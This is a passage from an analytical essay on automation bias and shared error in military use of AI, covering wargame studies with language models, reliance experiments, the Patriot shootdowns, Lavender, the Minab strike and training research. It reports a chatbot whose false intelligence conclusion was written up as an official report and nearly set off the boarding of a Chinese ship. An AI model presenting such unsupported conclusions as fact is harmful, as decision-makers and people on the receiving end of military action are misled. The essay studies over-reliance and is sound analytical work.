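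The officials' scepticism may already be out of date. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became part of daily life, and nearly three years have passed since the exercise. Unlike a classifier that only flags events, current language models can also supply a fluent explanation with the warning. The officials objected most to output they could not interpret, so such an explanation might reassure them even if it poorly described how the model had reached its answer.

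*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from 2025, offers some more recent evidence of wariness. It compared the reactions of people who received advice on a military ethical decision from a robot with those of people who received it from a human. Participants often doubted that the robot understood morality, and one wrote that it "only sees the end goal". No one described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

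Comments like these are weak evidence about what influenced a choice. People can nearly always find a reason for a choice after someone suggests it, and they may believe the reason came first. Skitka's students also followed an aid that they underrated.

### Experts and language models in the same wargame

Writers on military AI often cite a Stanford University wargame as evidence of how language models behave in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academic research and divided them into 48 teams. They then had language models simulate teams playing the same game. The human teams had no contact with the simulated teams and received no advice from a model, so the study measures how people and models differ, not how one influences the other.

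The game was set in 2026. Each team acted as the US National Security Council while many small Chinese militia boats confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to deal with a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Over the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions, ranging from diplomacy to invasion.

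For each simulated game, a single model wrote a discussion among six invented players and then their decision. The researchers based the invented players' backgrounds on the real players' survey answers. They used three OpenAI models and ran 80 games for each set-up.

At a coarse level, the models chose much as the experts did. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the human teams chose 16 of the 21 actions, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for nine. In the first move, all three models had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon, and in the second, for raising defence production. But GPT-3.5 was more willing to fire at the Chinese boats, while the other two preferred to gather intelligence and use cyber operations. Officials who all took advice from the same model might therefore drift towards the same few actions, and which actions those were would depend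 on the model.

The simulated discussions are the part of the study most relevant to groupthink. The invented players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". It persisted when they instructed the models to have the players reach agreement through discussion. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions.

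One model wrote all six parts, so no player had a doubt to suppress, and this harmony is not groupthink in Janis's sense. It could still mislead someone who treated it as a real debate. If a staff officer asks a chatbot to argue through a plan as a lawyer, an admiral and a diplomat, the record may show three advisers agreeing when it contains only one opinion.

The results also give a rough estimate of how much the teams varied. Among teams that had chosen de-escalation in the first move, 65 per cent of human teams and 86 per cent of teams simulated by GPT-4o turned to aggressive actions in the second. Two randomly chosen human teams from this group would therefore have made the same choice about 55 per cent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), compared with 76 per cent for two GPT-4o teams. GPT-4 was closer to the experts, at 61 per cent. The margins of error are wide, and "aggressive" covers actions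 of very different severity, but the estimate suggests that running one model many times gives a narrower range of answers than asking many teams of experts.

Each human team handed in one joint decision, so it is impossible to tell how much opinions varied within a team. A team of four or five people might have been unanimous, or it might have followed its most senior member over everyone else's objections. Distinguishing these cases was unnecessary because the experiment's purpose was to compare people with machines.

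OpenAI has since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. Lamparth and colleagues expected later models to write better discussions, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o already wrote better ones than GPT-3.5. Their results give less reason to expect that later models will make decisions more like those of experts, because GPT-4o, the newest of the three, matched the human teams on the fewest actions.

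### Members of the public as stand-ins for soldiers

Two other studies often come up in debates about military AI, although their participants were members of the public. Both are useful for studying reliance because participants received advice and researchers observed whether they took it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. They were told that the advice came from either a human or an AI, and that this adviser was either highly competent or less so.

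Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it. They expected those who know a little to trust it too much, because they feel that they understand it but have not learned where it fails, and those who know a lot to come closer to relying on it as much as it deserves. As predicted, respondents with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice, those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence also affected their responses.

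Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft with decision aids in the armed forces, and that there is no reason to think they would do the task differently from anyone else. This is reasonable for new conscripts but less convincing for trained operators. According to Horowitz and Kahn, how much people rely on an AI depends on how much they know about AI and how confident they are in their own ability, and military training is likely to change both. Trained operators may follow the same curve, but they are probably at a different point on it from the average adult, so the survey cannot predict how much they would rely on an AI.

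The curve also suggests a risk for teams, which the survey did not test. If everyone in a unit has taken the same short introduction to AI, they may all be at the stage where people trust it too much. They would then accept the same wrong advice without influencing one another. A unit with complete beginners, enthusiasts and engineers would be more likely to disagree about whether to follow it.

In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants judged under uncertainty whether people in a visual display were enemy combatants or civilians, and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed. In the first experiment, the robot was either physically present or on a screen, which made no difference to how much participants trusted it. In the second, participants trusted the most humanlike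 of several virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike.

The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information about the target, yet participants reversed their decisions in response to it. "Overtrust" is a fair description, because trust in a random adviser is never justified. If a participant's first judgment is right 70 per cent of the time and she reverses it whenever the robot disagrees, she will be right in only 30 per cent of those cases.

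Holbrook and colleagues' experiments show that random advice from a machine can lead people to reverse a judgment about killing, but not how often soldiers would do so. Rules of engagement, practice at identifying threats and the prospect of a commander's questions afterwards might make soldiers keep to their own judgment. But their superiors may have bought the system and expect them to use it. A real system would be right more often than a random one, so deferring to it would do less damage on average and be easier to justify.

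Neither study tested an AI product that could now be obsolete. Horowitz and Kahn described an AI adviser in a survey scenario from 2023 or earlier, and Holbrook's robots didn't need to be good at recognising targets. But many more people have used a chatbot since then, so fewer are complete beginners. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, many may have moved from distrusting AI to trusting it too much.

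### From one operator to a whole unit

The officials in the tabletop exercise refused to act on an AI's warning alone, while Holbrook's participants reversed life-and-death decisions because of random advice. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. The officials had time to talk, could ask for more evidence and did not have to give an answer that would be scored. Holbrook's participants had to make a decision about an ambiguous image. In a real operation, a committee in London or Washington resembles the officials, while an operator at a screen is closer to Holbrook's participants. The committee's scepticism would offer little protection if the operators who produce its evidence accept all of the system's output.

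| Study | Who took part | AI and date | Who saw its output | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers studying intelligence | deepCOM, 2024 or earlier | 14 soldiers, each using their own queries | Each soldier with seven experts |
| Hughes and colleagues | 30 interviewees and 16 senior officials | Imaginary classifier, 2024 | The 16 officials, together | Officials' reactions with normal practice, in words only |
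| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts in 48 teams | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2023–24 | No human player | Human teams with simulated ones |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Adviser in a survey, 2023 or earlier | Survey respondents | Reliance at different levels of AI knowledge |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Members of the public | Robots that disagreed at random, 2024 or earlier | Participants in both experiments | Decisions before and after the advice |

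The last column matters because units whose members rely on advice at the same rate can perform quite differently. Suppose five operators each identify a target correctly 70 per cent of the time and decide by majority. Without advice, the majority is right in 84 per cent of cases. If the operators then use a system that is right only half the time, and each switches to its answer in half of the cases where it differs from her own, each operator's accuracy falls to 60 per cent.

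If the system gives each of the five operators a separate random answer, the majority is right in 68 per cent of cases and all five are wrong in 1 per cent. If it gives them all the same random answer, the majority is right in 60 per cent and all five are wrong in almost 6 per cent. As with the nine analysts, testing the operators one at a time would not reveal the difference.

That calculation assumes that each operator decides independently how far to trust the system, but operators may influence each other's trust. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analyses cases in which a person's trust in an AI depended on how other people interacted with it, beyond any effect of its reputation or anyone's endorsement. An analyst who sees three colleagues sign off the system's summaries without opening the sources may stop opening them too. An experiment in which everyone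 works alone cannot detect this influence, so it may understate how quickly a unit comes to rely on the same tool.

The Munich data could provide a first measurement with little extra work. The AI search is known to have been wrong on the two trap questions. Nitzl and colleagues could count how often two soldiers with the tool gave the same wrong answer to these questions, and compare this with the rate among soldiers without it. There are 91 possible pairs in the first group and 105 in the second, but two questions and 29 people would support only a tentative answer. Because the soldiers did not confer, the comparison would measure identical errors from a common tool, but not what happens once the members of a unit start to talk.

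## What have real military cases shown?

Crews and staffs in real operations talk to one another, unlike the soldiers in Munich, and work under pressure that no laboratory can reproduce. But investigators and journalists usually study an operation because something went wrong, and in hindsight almost any disaster involving a computer can look like the result of blind trust in it.

Setting a test in advance makes that mistake less likely. A case supports the claim that a machine led a group into shared error only if it meets three conditions:

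1. Several people relied on the same machine output.
2. Evidence against that output was within their reach at the time.
3. Their agreement took the place of checking.

If only one person relied on the output, the case shows ordinary automation bias. If no contrary evidence was available, nobody could have caught the error, however independently they thought. The hardest condition to establish is that people did not check the output because others agreed with it, since this requires knowing their reasons.

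### The Patriot and the British Tornado

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that worked at the edge of space. Patriots work lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to misidentify an object. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

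The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, on 22 March, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

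The Patriot's computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as hostile, so anyone who treated the missing reply as a separate reason to fire was counting the same evidence twice. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure.

The board named eight contributory factors, most of them outside the Patriot crew's control. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through another battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If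 the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

The Tornado case does not meet the test. The crew relied on a single display, but the information most likely to correct it was at a headquarters they could barely reach. Neither summary describes crew members reassuring one another. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, an online archive, nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground systems during the war. That makes the symbol look implausible now, but the crew could not have known it in the first days.

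### Two batteries and a Navy jet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system remained in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and decided the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered the launch of two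 missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The more often the two batteries would make the same mistake, the less confidence the second report should have added. Suppose that after the first report there is an even chance that the missile is real, and that the second battery would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time. If the second battery reports a nonexistent missile only 1 per cent of the time, whatever the first has reported, its report raises the chance to 99 per cent. But if it repeats the first battery's false reports 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 53 per cent. Two batteries with the same type of radar and software may be closer to the 80 per cent case.

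Hawley gives a different account of the shooting. He says that radar interference had produced a false missile track, and that the tactical director at the battalion command post said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the jet instead.

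If Hawley is right, the agreement between the batteries may have persuaded the director to get ready, but it didn't lead anyone to decide to fire. The public accounts don't settle the matter, and the full reports of the Army's inquiry boards are classified.

It is also unclear how much contrary evidence the crews had. An Army board concluded that there was enough to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias. But a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said operators were already seeing spurious missiles on their screens and wondering if they were real. At least some crews therefore had reason to doubt a missile track.

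The F/A-18 case comes closer to meeting the test than the Tornado case. People at three sites relied on matching outputs from similar machines, and the match raised their confidence, according to the official summary. The summary does not show that they would have checked more carefully without the match. There is also no sign that anyone suppressed a doubt to preserve harmony, so the case looks more like a cascade built on the same kind of tool than groupthink in Janis's sense.

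### What the investigations blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, considered the Patriot a substantial success in Iraq overall because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the board found that the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties.

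Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the causes back further. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it. Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but developers had not fully fixed the problem, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts and taught them routine drills. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded the operators' skill at following other air traffic.

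Hawley thinks automation bias played a part but warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. He had warned about using the automatic mode in 1992, so he had some incentive to see the shootings as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board made a similar criticism, which makes his account more credible.

If all crews learn to trust the same system without question, a second crew adds little protection. The Patriot crews had learned to rely on a machine's judgment. Shared training did not make forecasters' errors more alike in the Good Judgment Project, but those forecasters had learned a method for making their own judgments.

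### The report on a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The ship was said to be carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express, which relays CNN's account, troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

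The report passed through at least four stages at which someone could have assumed that it had already undergone a check:

1. The analyst, at Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest that came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined classified intercepts with public information and reached the false conclusion. To the analyst, this could have looked like a finding that several kinds of evidence supported.
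2. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says the result was in the standard format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. A reader would normally assume that a person had weighed the evidence behind such a document.
3. The report circulated across the military. Its recipients could have assumed that someone at the originating command had reviewed it, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which checks it went through.
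4. Commanders began preparing an operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says they treated the report as accurate. The people readying the aircraft and boarding teams could have taken their orders as a sign that someone senior had confirmed it.

These are assumptions that readers could reasonably have made. The published accounts do not establish what each of them thought.

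The case meets the first two conditions of the test. Several people acted on one machine's output, and contrary evidence was available, since officials found the mistake by examining the intelligence behind the report. It is less clear that agreement replaced checking. Each recipient may have trusted whoever sent the report, without any group discussion. That would be closer to the "layering" that the Senate committee found in the Iraq estimate than to groupthink.

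The accounts also differ on who caught the error. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", while others, including NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, refer only to officials. The case supports keeping experienced analysts on staff if they recognised that the conclusion was implausible, or moving the routine pre-operation review earlier if that review uncovered the error.

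CNN relied on four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so their reports don't corroborate one another any more than Curveball's did. The four sources may also have learned some details from one another. Their account is specific enough to take seriously, but an official inquiry could still change important parts of it.

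### Lavender: an allegation about target lists

The best-known claims about excessive trust in military AI concern an Israeli program called Lavender. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

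The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. Without the target files or an independent inquiry, outsiders cannot tell how much checking analysts did.

If the allegations about Lavender are accurate, they describe individual automation bias on a very large scale, but not clearly a group error. Many officers would have relied on the same program, but each seems to have approved separate names, so colleagues would have had no joint conclusion to reinforce. The officers' errors could still follow a pattern if Lavender repeatedly misidentified the same kind of civilian as a militant.

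### Minab: a warning that did not reach the planners

An American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 killed more than 150 people, including over 120 children, according to Business Today. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error, though many people had at first suspected AI.

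Press accounts point to a record-keeping failure. Business Today cites a Bloomberg report that an analyst had noted in a digital tool, years earlier, that the former naval site was now a school. Nobody had linked that tool to the main target database, so the planners kept using outdated information. Military Times, citing CNN's sources, reports that Central Command had based the coordinates on old Defense Intelligence Agency data, but says officials still have not explained whether a person verified the target.

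This differs from the failure in the ship case. At Minab, on these accounts, a person had already found and recorded the correct information, but it did not reach the people choosing targets. A devil's advocate among the planners might have demanded a fresh check, but encouraging the analyst to speak up would not have helped, because the analyst had already done so. The planners needed a link between the two databases, or a rule requiring someone to confirm old entries before a strike.

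Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### How widely the military shares these tools

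The ship report is more worrying because the Defense Department plans to spread chatbots throughout the armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to do this in January 2026. The memo, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, calls for giving leading American models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel at every level of classification.

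The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar. That is about 43 per cent of the three million. They had entered tens of millions of prompts. If the total was 50 million, the average user entered about 38, or fewer than two a week. Access is widespread, but the figures don't measure how many people use the platform for intelligence or how often colleagues rely on the same answer.

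Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings. The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense One reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a podcast that his core concern was dependence on a single untrustworthy tool. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists deals this year involving xAI's Grok, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. More suppliers make the Pentagon less dependent on one company, but their models may still share many errors.

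Experts cited by Hindustan Times say there is no single standard for verifying what these tools produce, because different parts of the government use different tools under different orders. A commander who receives AI-assisted reports from two offices may therefore not know how either office checked its report.

### What the cases can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened. The F/A-18 investigation shows that trained operators can treat matching reports from similar machines as confirmation. If CNN's account is right, a chatbot's false answer can become an official report and set a military operation in motion. Both cases are evidence that people in the chain of command will not always catch the error in time.

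These cases cannot show how often this happens. Even for the Patriot, the rate depends on the denominator. Hawley divides the two shootings by the 11 times American units fired and gets 18 per cent. Dividing them by the 41,000 coalition sorties gives about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate far lower. All of these figures measure how often a Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft, not how often a crew accepted a wrong classification because others agreed with it.

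No public count exists of intelligence reports written with the help of chatbots, or of how many of them were false. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. The known errors are unrepresentative, because the public hears mostly about those that cause a disaster or that someone catches and discloses. A false report that only sends a patrol to the wrong place may never become known. Analysts also write false reports without AI, so a count of AI errors alone would not show whether chatbots had made the problem worse.

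An agency could estimate the rate by drawing a random sample of finished reports, some written with AI and some without, and having people who had not seen the conclusions reassess the original evidence. The sample would have to include reports that nobody had questioned. Where several offices had covered the same question, the reviewers could also count how often those offices made the same mistake.

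## Does training make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations?

The British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado partly blamed training, which had taught Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. If training can make people trust a machine too much, it might also be redesigned to teach them to catch the machine's mistakes. Experiments give this idea some support, but the gains are narrow, and the experimenters counted errors without checking whether trained people still made the same ones.

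### Heng's programme

Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies security policy at the University of Tokyo, proposes a three-part programme for governments that use AI when deciding whether to go to war. Education should teach analysts and leaders how AI works and where it fails. A challenge function, which obliges or entitles someone to contest an assessment before anyone acts on it, should make them use that knowledge. Institutions should support both through leaders who visibly welcome objections, audit trails of who did what, and procedures that let analysts demand an explanation before they accept a machine's output. Heng considers education necessary but insufficient, because people must also feel obliged to object.

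He wants the teaching to differ by role. Analysts who work with raw material need to understand technical measures such as precision and recall. Suppose 50 satellite images show missile launchers, and a program flags 40 images, 36 of which do show launchers. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are correct, is 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of launcher images that it found, is 72 per cent. An analyst who knows only the precision may not realise that the program missed 14 launcher images. A minister can leave these calculations to others, but should know that an impressive analysis may lack vital evidence, and that a model may miss situations that were rare in its training data.

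Heng also wants analysts to work early with the system they will use, so that they know its record before a crisis. He recommends cross-training, in which people learn their teammates' jobs, along with role-playing games, wargames and commissioned fiction.

The evidence behind these ideas is uneven. Heng cites Holbrook's experiments and Horowitz and Kahn's survey, which show that people can trust machines too much but don't show that a course corrects this. For early exposure, he relies on the Turing Institute's 2022 consultations, which found that analysts consider a model's past performance when deciding how much effort to spend on its output. That suggests experience will influence them, though not necessarily for the better. For cross-training, he cites a 2025 study of eSports players who were used to working with machines. Unlike intelligence analysts, who may never find out whether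 a decision was good, players usually learn this quickly.

The games and stories are proposals. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as American and Chinese leaders deciding how to use AI. Heng suggests adapting such games to decisions about war. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has commissioned stories about future threats from the writers P. W. Singer and August Cole. In one story about AI, over-eager commanders break the rules of war. The laboratory believes that people absorb such lessons better from stories than from conventional teaching, but Heng cites no test of whether readers go on to accept fewer wrong recommendations.

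### What governments teach

In 2020 the US Defense Department published an AI education strategy that divides its people into six groups: those who lead AI, drive it, create it, facilitate it, embed it, or employ it as end users. They learn through open online courses, live sessions in small groups, virtual classrooms and a final project on the job. Dividing people this way fits Heng's advice to match training to roles, but the strategy is older than ChatGPT. By 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the department's generative AI platform, most of them presumably as end users. Giving all 1.3 million a four-hour exercise with individual feedback would take 5.2 million hours, or nearly 2,900 years of full-time work. An online course would be much cheaper, so it matters a great deal whether cheap training works.

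Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, warning of errors and biases and calling for a "human-centred" approach in which AI assists human judgment. The Air Self-Defense Force has stressed AI literacy education, and researchers at the naval staff college have called for more personnel who understand AI analysis. Heng observes that this policy, like those of other governments, contains little about the political leaders who decide whether to use force. Requiring human involvement also doesn't train people to know when to overrule the machine.

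The Turing Institute made more specific proposals for Britain. Hughes and colleagues found that technical knowledge varied greatly among senior decision-makers, and recommended basic briefings for them and their staff on how AI works and how its makers test it. They wanted the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy to find out what training analysts need. They also proposed short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely heavily on AI-derived intelligence. Specialists from across government would explain the system's main limitations and give officials time to consider its confidence ratings.

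Officials have little time to forget a briefing given just before a decision. But Hughes and colleagues made these briefings optional, so the officials who most need one may not attend. The researchers also said that training decision-makers was meant to build their trust in AI-derived assessments. That was understandable after an exercise in which officials had been very wary, but people can come to trust AI more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Hughes and colleagues expect that briefings may eventually become unnecessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI. However, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too heavily, so growing comfort could be a reason to continue the briefings.

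Few studies show whether such training helps intelligence analysts. Heng cites a review of AI-literacy research that covers journalists, construction workers, doctors, librarians and mechanical engineers, but he found almost no mention of intelligence analysts or the leaders they advise. The most direct tests of how training affects responses to wrong recommendations come from simulated cockpits and control rooms.

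### Warnings, orders and accountability

Skitka's comparison of solo pilots with two-person crews also tested three kinds of instruction. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and a second group that they had to. They told a third group that they had to check, and also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to prevent them.

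Participants told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who learned about the bias followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group.

Explaining the bias therefore worked better than ordering people to check. But participants who received the explanation still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, even though they had been taught about the bias that day and had gauges they knew were always right. According to Skitka's published summary, the training did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense because people can catch an event the aid has missed only by watching all the instruments, which is the work the aid was meant to spare them.

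Holding people accountable for their work has had mixed results. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that requiring some of them to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are simply more likely to feel accountable. In the chemical-plant experiment, people checked more when they expected feedback on their monitoring. A specific record of what someone has checked may have more influence than a general reminder of responsibility.

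### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology let trainees experience an automated aid's failures as well as hear about them. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, the aid suggested a diagnosis, which they could check by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

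In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe an experiment with 88 engineering students. The students first learned to diagnose faults without the automated aid and had to pass a test. The researchers then warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid got the first fault of the main session wrong. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5 per cent), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4 per cent).

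In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure examined an average of 97.4 per cent of the information needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. This difference lasted throughout the two-hour session, even as the students' trust in the aid recovered.

The improvement in accuracy depends on only a few people. After five correct diagnoses, six of the 22 students who had not experienced a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, while none of the 22 who had experienced one did. After twenty correct diagnoses, three students without that experience and two with it accepted the wrong one. The benefit may have faded as the aid kept performing well, although the students' steady checking suggests otherwise. With so few errors, the change could easily be due to chance.

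Experience of one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students on a similar simulator and excluded one from the analysis. They warned everyone that the aid might fail. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group but worked perfectly for the other. In the main session, it failed to report the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

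Of the students who had only received a warning, 80 per cent overlooked the first fault that the aid failed to report, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced such failures in practice. By the second unreported fault, the difference had almost disappeared (22 per cent compared with 18), presumably because the warned group had learned from the first. But 74 per cent of all the students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, and the two groups did so about equally often, so learning that the aid could miss a fault had not taught them to question its diagnoses.

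Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. In the brigade example, analysts who practise on false conclusions might question the 80 per cent figure and still never look for the blood-supply message that the system ranked 300th. Their training would also need to include missing evidence.

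Untrained students also accepted wrong diagnoses at very different rates in the two experiments, although both sets of researchers had warned them. Reichenbach's students had to show that they could diagnose faults themselves before taking part, which may have helped them. If so, an analyst's knowledge of the subject could matter more than her knowledge of AI. But the experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the gap, including how much of the repair the aid carried out.

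Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why their 11 students had accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the information they needed. Five had opened everything, but four of these could not correctly report what it showed. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. The fifth student understood the contradiction but approved the diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

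This adds a third possibility to Skitka's two explanations, which is that people may look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. A manager who makes analysts open every source and checks the software's log to confirm they did would not detect this. Training could instead have analysts say what each source shows before they approve the recommendation.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review co-written by Manzey, is more pessimistic than these results might suggest. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. People in these experiments still made errors after the training that helped most, so the evidence that training reduces particular errors is stronger than the evidence that it eliminates the bias.

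### Do the benefits last and transfer?

The best evidence of lasting effects comes from American intelligence research on ordinary human biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues compared instructional videos with computer games that gave players practice and personal feedback. The first of two experiments covered confirmation bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances, and the belief that other people are more biased than oneself. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does. City, University of London summarises the average reductions in bias:

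| Training | Immediately | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 25% | 19% |

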